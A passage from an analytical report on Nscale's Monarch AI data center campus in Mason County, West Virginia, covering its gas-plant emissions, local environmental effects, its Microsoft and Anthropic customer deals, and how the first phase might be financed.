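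EIP's figure for Monarch is much larger, probably because it includes methane. Bird and colleagues estimate that the campus would emit about 45.9 million short tons of greenhouse gases a year, almost as much as the roughly 48 million New York City released in 2024. They list this as their own estimate, not one from permit documents. An 8 GW plant with the same engines would emit about 35 million short tons of carbon dioxide, and adding methane at EPA's rate would bring the total to about 45 million. The estimate is therefore reasonable for the full campus but nearly four times too high for the plant in the permit application.

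The environmental group Stand.earth estimated that Monarch could raise Microsoft's emissions by 44% and would burn as much gas as more than 1.2 million homes, according to Briefly's *One Microsoft data center in West Virginia could raise the company's emissions*. The number of homes looks low, because the average American home with gas uses about 65,000 cubic feet a year, and at that rate the first phase would burn as much as nearly 2 million homes. The 44% estimate depends on whether Microsoft goes ahead as the customer and how much of the plant's emissions it counts as its own.

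### Whether the carbon could go underground

In 2023, Fidelis planned to bury about 10 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year at the site, more than Monarch's first phase would emit. The exclusive rights to store carbon dioxide under state land date from that plan. But a company has to capture the gas before storing it, and the only capture equipment with an air permit is part of the proposed wood-burning plant.

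WVDEP's fact sheet for that plant describes an amine absorber, in which a liquid chemical soaks up carbon dioxide from the wood boiler's exhaust. Exhaust from Monarch's 864 engines would not pass through the absorber.

Three things would have to happen before storage could reduce Monarch's emissions:

- Nscale would need capture equipment for the engines. The exhaust is only about 5% carbon dioxide, compared with 12% or more at a coal plant, and it would come from hundreds of engines spread over 12 power nodes. Collecting it would be expensive, and the equipment would use some of the power intended for the computers.
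- Someone would need a federal Class VI permit to inject the carbon dioxide. An air permit doesn't cover this, and no injection permit for the site appears to have been issued.
- The project would need money. The state approved up to $62.5 million in forgivable loans, but for the hydrogen project, and that would cover very little of a capture system for a 2 GW plant.

The strongest reason Nscale might still capture the carbon dioxide is a federal tax credit of up to $85 for each metric ton stored underground. If Nscale captured 90% of the first phase's emissions at full output, the credit could be worth about $600 million a year, which might justify a serious study. But the companies designed the first phase for speed, and adding capture would make it slower and more complicated. The engines' carbon dioxide will probably go into the air.

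### The Sierra Club's ranking

In November 2026, the Sierra Club, a national environmental group, placed Monarch among the 12 data center projects with on-site gas plants that could emit the most carbon dioxide. Together, the 12 could emit nearly 180 million short tons a year from more than 45 GW of generation. The Sierra Club's *Artificial Intelligence, Real Pollution* also estimates emissions from all other data center projects with their own gas plants and from those that buy power from utilities. For projects with their own gas plants, it mostly used EIP's data from September.

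Monarch's rank among the 12 depends on the campus size used. At 2.1 GW, the size in the air permit application, it would emit about 9 million short tons of carbon dioxide, which is 5% of the total for the 12 and well below their average of 15 million. At 8 GW it would be near the top. EIP's July list, which used a figure of that size, ranked it second in the country. The Sierra Club acknowledges in a note that the application covers only 2.1 GW.

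The study also describes the 12 projects as "permitted to emit" their totals, but Monarch had no permit. All of these figures are for potential emissions, which suits a study of what could happen by 2030. They overstate what is likely, because many announced data centers will be late or smaller than planned, and some will never open.

Nick Preservati of the state's Office of Energy told West Virginia Watch that Monarch's maximum emissions are in line with those of existing power plants, and in some cases lower. That is correct for carbon dioxide, since a coal plant producing the same electricity would emit about twice as much, along with more sulfur dioxide and mercury. The comparison is badly wrong for formaldehyde, because coal boilers burn their fuel much more completely. The 1.3 GW Mountaineer coal plant, also in Mason County, would emit less than a ton of formaldehyde a year at EPA's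 standard rate, compared with Monarch's 299 tons.

The comparison is also less reassuring because Monarch isn't replacing a coal plant. It is off the grid and serves new demand, so the coal plants will keep running and Monarch will add to their pollution.

### Water and flooding

How much cooling water Monarch would take from the Ohio River is unconfirmed and depends mostly on the type of cooling. The liquid that cools the chips circulates in a closed loop, but the heat still has to leave the building. Dry coolers work like a car radiator and use almost no water, while cooling towers evaporate water to remove heat.

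If Nscale used cooling towers for the whole 1.8 GW peak, they would evaporate about 17 million gallons a day. That is about seven times the household use of Mason County's roughly 25,000 people, but only about 0.05% of the river's average flow, and well under 1% even in a severe drought. A water shortage is therefore unlikely to be a serious problem here, though it can be for data centers in dry states. The temperature and chemical content of any water Nscale returned to the river would deserve more attention.

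So far, residents have had more trouble with rainwater. WVDEP found that the July 11 storm overwhelmed the site's stormwater and erosion controls, which contributed to flooding and left sediment in a neighboring residential area (Schulz, 2026, *Data Center Development Faces State Intervention For Failing To Prevent Flooding*). Clearing land removes the plants and soil that slow rainwater, so construction sites need ponds and barriers to slow it instead.

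Nearby neighborhoods reportedly flooded again in September, when runoff carried debris from the site onto adjacent properties. Nscale told a local television station that it would pay for the damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Plans to Move Chestnut Grove* (2026), which summarizes reporting by 404 Media. A second flood two months after the state ordered repairs suggests that those repairs were inadequate or late.

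### Noise, light and dust

Each engine is larger than those on the biggest towboats on this part of the Ohio River, and about 720 of them would run day and night at peak demand. Nscale officials have promised earthen berms, trees, and systems inside the buildings to shield nearby homes from the noise.

As a rough estimate, suppose that each engine, inside its hall, produces 75 decibels at 7 meters, which is typical of a well-enclosed generator. A kilometer away, one engine would produce about 32 decibels, but 720 would produce about 61, similar to a conversation. Guidelines for nighttime noise near homes are usually around 40 to 45 decibels. Berms might remove 5 to 15 decibels, so Nscale would also need much quieter halls or more distance to meet those guidelines. Large engines also produce a lot of low-frequency noise, which is the hardest to block.

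HB 2014 prevents the county from enforcing its own limits on noise or light at the campus. Unless the state sets conditions, residents must rely on the company's promises. The trees and berms could also screen some of the light from a campus that operates all night, but Nscale's plans for lighting are unconfirmed.

Dust has been a problem since the first weeks of construction. A state inspector recorded "large dust clouds" at the site in the spring, measuredai reports, and residents of the adjoining subdivision also complained. Morgan King raised concerns about public health and Microsoft's climate goals, but thought enough community pushback could still improve the project. Some homeowners near the site have resisted Nscale's buyout offers, and noise limits and a strict air permit are more useful to them than a good price for their homes.

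### The chestnut grove

The best-known local dispute concerns 15 to 20 American chestnut trees at the former state nursery, which showed promising resistance to the chestnut blight. In the fall of 2026, social media posts claimed that bulldozers would destroy them after November 1. Nscale told 404 Media that it had never planned to "bulldoze the nursery or cut down the trees" and didn't yet own the land, which is subject to a purchase option signed in 2023. The governor's office announced on October 10 that workers would move the trees elsewhere on the property in late 2027, and Nscale has agreed to pay. But Amy Metheny, a forest pathologist with the state chapter of The American Chestnut Foundation, expects the move to kill the trees within two to five years. The state replies that they are already declining and that careful relocation may help, though it expects to lose some. All the trees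 have the blight, but most have survived with it for 35 years, which is a good reason to leave them in place. The grove covers a little over an acre, less than 0.1% of the campus, so Nscale could probably build around it.

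## The Microsoft letter of intent and the Anthropic contract

Who rents the computers at Monarch determines how much of its gas plant Nscale builds and how heavily the plant runs. In March 2026, Microsoft was the expected tenant and had signed a letter of intent covering the whole first phase, but it withdrew over the summer. On August 25, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed a contract for the first of the three planned buildings. As of early December, it was the only customer known to have signed for space at Monarch.

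### What Microsoft signed in March

Under the letter, Nscale would supply up to 1.35 GW of compute capacity on Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, in several stages starting in late 2027. An NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack that holds 72 Rubin graphics chips (GPUs, which do most of the computation in AI) and 36 Vera processors, which coordinate them. The biggest AI models don't fit on a single GPU, so very fast links between the GPUs let software use them almost as if they were one large chip. The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026) put the order at around 430,000 GPUs, or about 6,000 racks.

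Nscale said the letter combined "an initial multi-year compute services term" with a long-term data center lease. In a compute service, Nscale would own and run the chips and sell Microsoft the use of them. In a lease, Microsoft would rent the building with its power and cooling, and would normally bring its own machines. The word "initial" suggests that the service would come first and the lease would continue after it. That would have suited Nscale, because AI chips earn most of their money in the first five or six years, while buildings and gas engines can last for decades. A long lease would have kept a tenant in place after the first chips were out of date.

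A letter of intent records what two companies plan to put into a later contract. Some terms may be binding, such as confidentiality or a period of exclusive negotiation, but either side can usually drop the main deal without paying anything. The text of this letter isn't public. In August, measuredai described it as non-binding and pointed out that the entire first phase depended on it.

Microsoft in effect got priority for a scarce site, probably at little cost. Nscale got a well-known prospective tenant it could name to investors and suppliers, but it also took on most of the risk, since it was buying AIPCorp and its engine order without a binding commitment from any tenant.

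Microsoft had reasons to be careful. Nscale's release put its "current capacity" at over 1 GW, but the company was running about 70 MW at most, so the larger figure must have included sites it had yet to build. In the same release, Microsoft executive Jon Tinter described a mix of owned data centers, leased ones and "strategic collaborations", but gave no size or date for Monarch.

### How Microsoft left

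The best account of Microsoft's withdrawal comes from one anonymous person quoted in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026). According to this person, Microsoft withdrew while reviewing its data center portfolio and how much of its power comes from on-site generation. Google also held talks about the capacity and dropped out after reviewing its own computing needs and spending. Microsoft declined to comment, and Google didn't respond. Bloomberg separately reported that Microsoft had withdrawn.

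These explanations are plausible, but they also suit Nscale. A source close to Nscale would naturally attribute the failures to the customers' internal reviews and leave out doubts about the site. The part about on-site generation is harder to dismiss as an internal matter. Off-grid gas power is Monarch's main selling point, and it seems to have counted against the campus with its first customer. Microsoft's climate goals may also have played a part, though Capelouto's source didn't mention them.

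Google's case is weaker evidence about Monarch. Google had just raised its capital spending forecast, and its executives had told investors that they were prioritizing frontier AI development, which runs on Google's custom hardware, so a campus designed around Nvidia racks was probably never an ideal fit.

On August 25, the day Anthropic signed, Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* still cited the Microsoft letter as the customer commitment at Monarch, although Microsoft was no longer interested. Nscale may have had legal reasons to stay quiet just before its IPO, but anyone following the campus through its announcements would have thought the whole first phase was reserved.

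No definitive Microsoft contract for Monarch had come to light by early December 2026. The S-1 also makes a hidden one very unlikely. It puts the Microsoft and Anthropic contracts at up to $88.4 billion combined, as Rijo reports, and Anthropic accounts for $44.6 billion of that. The remaining $43.8 billion is for Microsoft, and reports on the filing connect it with sites in Texas, Britain, Portugal and Norway. At the price Anthropic agreed to pay, 1.35 GW of computing would be worth far more than that:

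$44.6 billion ÷ 460 MW ≈ $97 million per MW

$97 million × 1,350 MW ≈ $131 billion

$43.8 billion is too little to cover both a contract on the scale of the March letter and Microsoft's other orders from Nscale. But Microsoft might have negotiated a lower price, and a plain lease would be worth much less because it leaves out the chips.

### Microsoft's other contracts with Nscale

Microsoft remains one of Nscale's two largest customers. Most of its business with Nscale dates from the fall of 2025, when it ordered about 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, the generation before Vera Rubin, for sites in Europe and the United States. Computer Weekly reported that this order was separate from an agreement a month earlier to build a supercomputer at Loughton, in southeast England.

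More than half of the chips are for Texas. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025) reported that the site would have up to 240 MW of capacity and open in the third quarter of 2026.

Narvik, in northern Norway, has the opposite history to Monarch's. OpenAI had promoted the campus as part of its Stargate program and was expected to be a customer, but the talks ended without a contract. Microsoft then agreed in April 2026 to rent 30,000 Vera Rubin chips there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026), on top of an earlier commitment of $6.2 billion. So a month after signing the Monarch letter, Microsoft was still willing to sign firm contracts with Nscale for the same generation of chips. Its withdrawal from West Virginia therefore looks more like a decision about that site, or about gas power,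 than a loss of confidence in Nscale.

Nscale has delivered only a small part of what Microsoft ordered. In September, it had 25,000 GPUs in operation for all its customers, out of 461,000 active and contracted, according to *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026). Even if all 25,000 had been for Microsoft, they would have made up about an eighth of the GB300 order.

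### The Anthropic agreement

Nscale and Anthropic signed their contract on August 25, 2026. Aker, a Norwegian shareholder in Nscale, disclosed it in a stock exchange notice that gave its value as about $45 billion but did not name the customer. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* cited Reuters for the name, and Nscale's S-1 confirmed in September that the customer was Anthropic. Resvoll (2026), in *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale*, reported that Anthropic's prospectus describes extensive commitments to Nscale.

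Anthropic will pay up to $44.6 billion over six years for about 460 MW of computing, all of it in the first building. The agreement is much smaller than the Microsoft letter but much firmer:

| | Microsoft letter of intent | Anthropic agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | August 25, 2026 |
| Compute capacity | Up to 1.35 GW | About 460 MW |
| Vera Rubin GPUs | About 430,000 | About 147,000 (estimate) |
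| First delivery | Late 2027 | Late 2027 |
| Length | Multi-year service, then probably a long lease | Six years |
| Value | Not disclosed | Up to $44.6 billion |
| Binding | No | Yes, but Anthropic can terminate if financing falls through |
| Position in December 2026 | Microsoft has withdrawn | No sign of termination |

The estimate of 147,000 GPUs for Anthropic assumes the same power per chip as the Microsoft plan. It fits Nscale's total of 461,000 fairly well. Microsoft's 200,000 GB300 and 30,000 Vera Rubin chips, plus Anthropic's 147,000, come to 377,000. That leaves 84,000 for other customers, including Figure AI, a robot maker that agreed in August to rent up to 100,000.

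On this estimate, Anthropic would pay around $300,000 per chip over the life of the contract, while Microsoft's contracts average about $190,000. This suggests that Nscale didn't have to sell the space cheaply after Microsoft left. It doesn't prove that Anthropic overpaid, because Vera Rubin chips are faster and use more power than the GB300s that make up most of Microsoft's order, and the contracts may run for different periods.

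Anthropic needed the capacity more than Microsoft or Google, which both passed on it. Demand for Claude had grown so fast earlier in the year that Anthropic had to tighten usage limits for some customers, and it eased them only after renting more than 300 MW from SpaceX. Microsoft and Google own large fleets of data centers and can wait for a better site. Anthropic rents much of its computing, and The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* lists other recent agreements with Fluidstack for $50 billion and SpaceX for $45 billion. Because it has several suppliers, Anthropic can take a chance on a campus that has no engines yet, since a delay at one site would be harmful but not disastrous.

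I don't think the refusals by Microsoft and Google should count for much against the site by themselves.

### Delivery and payment

Nscale is due to start providing the capacity in late 2027, probably one wing of the building at a time. The dates for each wing and any penalties for missing them are unconfirmed.

Delay would be expensive because the contract, spread evenly over six years, is worth about $620 million a month once the whole building is running. Dina (2026) reports in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* that Nscale expected revenue of $307.5 million for the first nine months of 2026, so one month of the Anthropic contract would bring in twice as much. Nscale would get the money later if a late start moved the six years back, but would lose some of it for good if the late start shortened them.

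Customers sometimes pay part of the price in advance, which reduces how much a supplier has to borrow for chips. The size of any prepayment by Anthropic is unconfirmed. The closest public figure is the $19.2 billion in future customer cash that *What the Price Believes* (Collins, 2026) takes from the S-1. That figure isn't specific to Anthropic and may include ordinary payments made as customers use the service, so subtracting it from the cost of Monarch would be a mistake.

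The end of the contract is also a concern. The agreement is known only as a six-year deal, with no sign of the long lease Microsoft had planned. If Nscale starts on time, Anthropic could leave around the end of 2033, when the engines and buildings would still have most of their working lives left. Nscale would then need either a renewal or new chips and a new customer. Anthropic may have options to extend, but none has been disclosed.

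### Anthropic's right to terminate

Anthropic can reportedly terminate the agreement if Nscale doesn't secure financing by a deadline. The deadline's date is unconfirmed. No lender or investor had committed the financing when Nscale filed its S-1 in September.

Such a clause is reasonable from Anthropic's side. A company that plans its products around 460 MW of computing needs to know early if the data center won't be built, so that it can look elsewhere. Without the clause, it might have to wait years for a supplier that had run out of money.

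The clause makes it harder for Nscale to borrow, because lenders to AI data centers mainly look at the customer's promise to pay, and this promise can lapse if the lenders take too long. Nscale can still solve this by signing the loan and meeting the condition at the same time, as developers of power plants and pipelines regularly do. The difficulty is the amount, because few companies with Nscale's short record have raised so much for one site.

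The clause also affects how to read Nscale's total contract value, the sum that customers may pay over the life of their contracts. Before the Anthropic deal, Nscale told prospective investors that it had about $51 billion of contracted revenue. By August 31 the total was $103.4 billion, and Anthropic accounts for about 85% of the increase. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* notes that these are multi-year commitments, and that Nscale hadn't disclosed how much of the total depended on construction milestones or other conditions. By November 12 the total was $105.8 billion, but only $6.4 billion of it came from active contracts. The rest, including all of Anthropic's share, was for services that Nscale hadn't started to provide.

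The November filing still lists the Anthropic deal at up to $44.6 billion, so Anthropic almost certainly hadn't terminated by then.

### Talks on a second deal

In October, DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* reported that the two companies were discussing another agreement of about the same size. At the August price, $45 billion would buy about 464 MW, almost exactly the capacity of one more building at Monarch. The second building is the obvious candidate, though the site is unconfirmed and the match may be a coincidence.

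The talks hadn't produced a signed contract by November 12. A deal of that size would have raised Nscale's total to almost $150 billion, but the total rose by only $2.4 billion between the end of August and the November filing. Neither company appears to have announced a second agreement by early December. Talks on this scale can take months, so the lack of a deal after a few weeks isn't a bad sign. It would also be sensible for Anthropic to see whether Nscale can finance the first building before ordering another.

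### Loughton and the cost of a missed date

Nscale lost a Microsoft contract at another site in the same year, and the delay there is much better documented. Computer Weekly's *AI infrastucture provider Nscale secures 11bn in series B funding* gave late 2026 as the planned opening date for the Loughton data center, where Microsoft and Nscale had promised Britain's largest supercomputer. The target later moved to 2027. Nscale then learned that the site wouldn't have enough grid power until the 2030s, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026).

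The Telegraph reported on October 18 that Microsoft had pulled out of Nscale's Loughton data centre, and Microsoft confirmed it the next day (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup*, 2026). Loughton lost its only publicly announced customer. Nscale says it remains committed to the £2 billion project and that its relationship with Microsoft is still strong (Ingham, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, 2026).

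EconoTimes noted that Reuters gave no reason for the withdrawal, so the link with the delay is an inference, though a strong one. A customer that ordered GB300 chips for 2027 has no use for them in the 2030s, when they will be several generations old. Microsoft may have had other reasons, but a delay of that length was sufficient reason to withdraw.

Nscale doesn't necessarily lose the customer over a shorter delay. The Texas site was due to open by the end of September 2026, but in the middle of that month Nscale had no data center running in the United States, so it probably missed the date. There has been no report of Microsoft leaving. At Narvik, Nscale replaced OpenAI with Microsoft, and at Monarch it replaced Microsoft with Anthropic for a third of the space. So far Nscale has been good at finding new tenants for sites where power is expected within a year or two, but it has found none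 for Loughton, where power isn't expected that soon.

Monarch belongs with Texas and Narvik for now. It doesn't need a grid connection, so the problem that ruined the Loughton schedule can't occur there. But it does need an air permit, a pipeline and hundreds of engines, and a long delay to any of them would leave Anthropic in the position Microsoft was in at Loughton. The contract would probably survive a delay of a few months, since Anthropic is short of computing capacity and other suppliers are also running late. After a two-year delay, the Vera Rubin chips in the contract would be well behind the newest generation, and Anthropic would have strong reason to renegotiate or leave.

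### How much of Monarch is under contract

Signed contracts cover about a third of Monarch's first phase and about 9% of the full campus. Dividing Anthropic's 460 MW by the 2 GW and 8 GW in Nscale's announcements understates these shares, at 23% and 6%, because it compares compute capacity with generating capacity.

A fairer comparison uses the engines meant for Anthropic's building, which are four nodes of 72:

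4 × 72 × 2.5 MW = 720 MW

| Compared with | Anthropic's part | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-phase compute capacity | 460 MW | 1,380 MW | 33% |
| 2 GW of generating capacity | 720 MW | 2,000 MW | 36% |
| 8 GW of generating capacity | 720 MW | 8,000 MW | 9% |

The second share is slightly higher than the first because the plant in the permit application is actually 2.16 GW. The compute total is exactly three times 460 MW, so Nscale probably revised its original figure of 1.35 GW to match the final size of the buildings.

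The other two buildings, with 920 MW of computing, have no known customer. At Anthropic's price they would bring in about $89 billion over six years, so filling them is one of the most important things Nscale could do. Collins values Nscale at $16 billion if it delivers its existing contracts, and argues that any higher price assumes Monarch will find customers for all its space and get its financing. Figure AI could conceivably take some of the space, since the site for its chips is unconfirmed, but even 100,000 GPUs would fill only about a third of the space.

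Monarch's position with customers is arguably better than it was in March, even though the announced deal covers less capacity. Microsoft's letter of intent was nonbinding and covered the whole first phase, whereas Anthropic has signed a contract for a third of that phase. Nscale has announced no contract or letter of intent for the remaining 6 GW or so of planned generation.

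## How the campus is to be paid for

Nscale needs about $71 billion to build and equip Monarch's first phase, more than 2,000 times its 2025 revenue. In early December 2026, it still had to raise at least $30 billion for the building that Anthropic has agreed to rent, according to *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney. No lender had publicly committed to provide the money.

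### What the $71 billion covers

The $71 billion figure comes from planning documents. The Next Web reported that it covers the full campus and the on-site power plant, including $47 billion for chips. The "full campus" is only the first phase, three buildings with about 1.35 GW of computing. If later phases cost as much per megawatt, the roughly 5 GW of computing that an 8 GW campus could support would cost around $260 billion.

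The $47 billion probably pays for complete servers. It comes to about $109,000 for each of the roughly 430,000 GPUs in the original plan, which is a lot for a bare GPU but reasonable if the price includes memory, processors and networking.

The other $24 billion would pay for the buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and power plant. The companies haven't published a breakdown, but gas engine plants typically cost around $2,000 per kilowatt. At that price, 2.16 GW would cost a little over $4 billion, or about 6% of the total, even though the power plant largely determines when Monarch can open.

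Public figures for the investment have varied widely:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Investment | What it probably covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Daniel Shapiro | $40 billion | Unclear |
| June | Nscale's website | More than $20 billion | Buildings and power plant |
| August | Planning documents | About $71 billion | Buildings, power plant and chips |
| September | Governor Morrisey | $69.2 billion | Probably the same |
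| November | Nscale's website | More than $69 billion | Probably the same |

The June figure appeared in an earlier version of Nscale's *Monarch Compute Campus West Virginia, United States*, which described almost the same first phase as the November version. measuredai reads the $20 billion as covering the campus and power plant but not the servers, which it estimates would cost roughly $50 billion more. Together these add up to almost exactly the later figures, so the cost didn't really triple in five months. The $40 billion that Shapiro gave in Hamilton's April report doesn't fit either definition, though it may include some of the chips.

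Governor Morrisey's $69 billion figure for "total client investment" is slightly suspect. He announced the increase less than a week after news of the $45 billion Anthropic deal, as Schulz reported, and adding that $45 billion to the $24 billion for everything except chips also gives $69 billion. That sum would wrongly count six years of rent as investment. More likely, the state and Nscale were using a slightly different version of the $71 billion budget.

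### How developers finance a data center

Few companies could pay for a campus like this from their own bank accounts. Developers usually combine several kinds of money:

1. The developer signs a customer for several years. The customer's promise to pay, which lenders rely on most, usually applies whether or not it uses all the capacity.
2. The developer sets up a separate company for the project, which holds the equipment and the right to the customer's payments. If the project fails, lenders can take those assets. They usually have only a limited claim on the parent company, and its other creditors have little claim on the project.
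3. The project company arranges a loan that it can draw in stages as equipment arrives. It pays interest on the money it has drawn and usually a small fee on the rest.
4. The customer may pay part of the price in advance, although it could lose the money if the developer fails.
5. The owner pays for the rest, usually by selling shares. Lenders want the owner to have money at risk, so that it takes the first losses and has a strong reason to finish the project.

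The loan should be mostly or fully repaid by the time the customer's contract ends, because chips lose value quickly. A lender still owed a large balance after six years would be relying on old chips or on a customer the developer hadn't found yet.

### The loans for Texas and North Carolina

Nscale used this approach in August for two smaller sites. Nscale (2026) announced on August 31 that it had closed two loan facilities with about $3 billion in commitments. The larger one provides up to $1.85 billion for the campus in Ward County, Texas, and the other up to $1.2 billion for a site in Madison, North Carolina.

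Both are senior secured delayed draw term loans. "Senior secured" means the lenders get paid before other creditors and have a claim on specific assets. "Delayed draw" means Nscale can borrow in stages, so the $3 billion is the most it can borrow. The amount it has drawn is unconfirmed. In Texas the borrower is a separate company, Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC.

Both loans received investment-grade ratings, which suggest a fairly low risk of default. Nscale has large losses, but the rating agencies were judging the loans, not the company as a whole. In Texas the expected payments come from Microsoft, one of the safest borrowers in the world, and its promise to pay is probably the main reason for the rating.

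The Texas loan will fund Nvidia systems that draw about 275 MW. The loan comes to only $6.7 million per megawatt, compared with about $34 million per megawatt for chips in Monarch's budget. Even allowing for cheaper chips in Texas, Nscale must be getting most of the money for that site elsewhere. It may come from Microsoft prepayments, Nscale's own funds or other loans. Data Centre Review mentions a separate loan secured on GPUs to fund hardware, financing for the Narvik site, and a revolving facility, which lets Nscale borrow, repay and borrow again across projects.

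Monarch differs from both sites in almost every way that matters to a lender:

| | Ward County, Texas | Madison, North Carolina | Anthropic's building at Monarch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | About 275 MW | Up to 40 MW | About 460 MW |
| Amount | Up to $1.85 billion | Up to $1.2 billion | At least $30 billion |
| Amount per megawatt | $6.7 million | $30 million | $65 million |
| What it funds | Chips, networks and cooling | Refitting the site, chips and networks | Buildings, power plant and chips |
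| Financing | Loan closed in August | Loan closed in August | None committed |

Nscale needs about ten times as much money for Anthropic's building as it arranged for both August sites together, and it has to seek that money earlier in the project. Lenders in Texas were paying mostly for chips, which they could in principle take back and sell. Before the chips arrive at Monarch, somebody has to pay for engines, pipes and half-finished buildings, which would be worth much less if the project stopped. The missing air permit adds to the risk, because a lender won't want to release billions of dollars for a power plant that Nscale isn't yet allowed to install.

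The $30 billion is also about $6 billion more than a third of the $71 billion budget. The difference could come from work that Nscale must finish before any building can open, such as roads, gas connections and site preparation. Interest during construction and a reserve for overruns would add more. Paying for that work first would make the other two buildings cheaper to finance, though they have no customers yet.

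### Whether the contract could repay a loan

Suppose that Nscale borrowed $24 billion of the $30 billion at 8% interest and repaid it in equal annual installments over the six years of the Anthropic contract:

Loan payments ≈ $5.2 billion a year

Contract revenue = $44.6 billion ÷ 6 ≈ $7.4 billion a year

That leaves about $2.2 billion a year for running costs and profit. Gas for this building would cost only about $130 million a year at $3 per million Btu, but Nscale would also have to pay for staff, maintenance, insurance, software and taxes.

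Nscale's own figures suggest that running costs could be high. The company told investors that its signed contracts could bring in about $18.1 billion a year in revenue and $13.6 billion in adjusted profit, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Adjusted profit normally leaves out interest and the falling value of the chips, so this implies running costs of about 25% of revenue. At that rate, the Anthropic building would have $5.6 billion a year to cover loan payments of $5.2 billion, a cushion of 7%, while lenders often want 20% or 30%.

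Monarch should do better than Nscale's average because Nscale would own the building and make its own power instead of renting space. If running costs were 10% of revenue, the cushion would be 29%. So the contract could probably support a loan of this size, but it would leave little room for a large cost overrun. A smaller loan would be safer, but Nscale would need more money from shareholders or from Anthropic.

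### The accounts in the S-1

Nscale filed its S-1 on September 18, 2026, to list on the New York Stock Exchange. Rijo reports that Nscale's revenue was $140.6 million in the first half of the year, up from $10.4 million a year earlier. The Energy Mag puts first-quarter revenue at about $37 million, so most of the first-half total came in the second quarter.

Nscale spent $189.6 million directly on providing its services, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, before depreciation on its chips. Young cloud companies often have such high costs because they pay for staff, power and space before their customers' chips are fully running. But because these costs exceed its revenue, Nscale's existing business can't help pay for Monarch.

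Nscale's net loss for the half-year was $1.02 billion, but that figure is a poor guide to how much money the company needs. After revenue, direct costs and $51.3 million for product and technology account for only about $100 million of the loss. The remaining $920 million came from items that, for a company like this, usually include depreciation, interest, share awards to staff, and changes in the accounting value of convertible financing. Some of these don't use cash, so Nscale probably didn't lose $1 billion in cash on its operations. But the loss also leaves out most of what Nscale spent on new equipment, because accountants spread that cost over several years.

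Nscale had $103.4 billion of contracts by August 31, but it was signing them much faster than it was installing chips. *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* (Dina, 2026) reported that about 25,000 of nearly 289,000 active or contracted chips were running earlier that month, before the Anthropic agreement. By the time of the S-1, the total had risen to 461,000 but about the same number were running, so the share in operation had fallen from 9% to 5%.

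The filing leaves the share price and the number of shares blank, as is normal at that stage. Nscale plans to use the proceeds for "general corporate purposes", including data center projects, so investors would not be funding Monarch alone.

### The forecast from March

The March forecast that The Information reported, with revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027, looks far too high.

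| Period | Revenue | Share of the 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | $140.6 million | 9% |
| First nine months, company estimate | $307.5 million | 21% |
| Full-year forecast from March | $1.5 billion | 100% |

To reach $1.5 billion, Nscale would need almost $1.2 billion in the last three months of the year, about seven times its third-quarter revenue. If revenue grew as fast as it did between the second and third quarters, the full-year total would be a little under $600 million. The late opening in Texas probably explains part of the shortfall.

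The 2027 revenue forecast is even harder to defend. Nscale later estimated revenue of $18.1 billion a year, assuming it carries out every signed long-term contract. Even if all the chips for those contracts were running from January 1, 2027, that year's revenue would be only 60% of the forecast. About $7.4 billion of the $18.1 billion would come from Anthropic, which isn't due to get its first chips until late 2027.

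The $30 billion may have been the annual rate of revenue Nscale hoped to reach by the end of 2027, rather than its revenue for that calendar year. At Anthropic's price, all 1.35 GW of the first phase would bring in about $22 billion a year, and Nscale's other contracts would raise the total to roughly $30 billion. Reaching that rate by the end of 2027 would still have required the whole first phase to open on the earliest dates in Nscale's March schedule.

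### Nvidia's money

On September 15, three days before the S-1, Nscale closed a $3.1 billion convertible financing, including $1 billion from Nvidia. Investors in a convertible financing can later exchange their claim for shares, often at a discount to the public offering price. TechFeed reported that Nscale had been seeking up to $3.5 billion from Nvidia and the investment firm Third Point. The S-1 still described the Anthropic build as having no committed financing, so this money wasn't reserved for Monarch.

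Nvidia is also Nscale's most important supplier. Critics of such deals worry that a supplier can create its own sales by funding its customers' purchases. In the late 1990s, the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to young telecom companies. The equipment makers' sales looked excellent until many of those customers failed and couldn't repay the loans.

The problem is that a supplier can make money overall even when its investment in a customer fails. Suppose that Nscale used Nvidia's $1 billion as the owner's share of a project and borrowed another $4 billion. If half of the $5 billion went to Nvidia for chips, and Nvidia kept its usual gross margin of more than 70%, it would earn at least $1.75 billion on the sale. That would more than cover the loss if its Nscale shares became worthless, whereas an ordinary shareholder would lose their entire investment.

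Nvidia can reasonably reply that it doesn't need to pay anyone to buy its chips, because demand for AI computing is very strong and it could probably sell the same chips to someone else. Its $1 billion investment in Nscale is also only about 2% of the $47 billion chip budget for Monarch's first phase. And the investment doesn't create the final demand, which comes from people and businesses paying to use Claude.

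This reply works as long as chips are scarce. If demand fell, Nvidia would have more reason to support its customers, and investors would find it harder to tell real orders from orders Nvidia had helped pay for. Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it has put money into both sides of the Monarch contract. A downturn could hurt Anthropic's revenue, Nscale's ability to borrow and the resale value of the chips all at once. The Information argued in March that once one heavily indebted AI cloud company fails, investors will flee the others.

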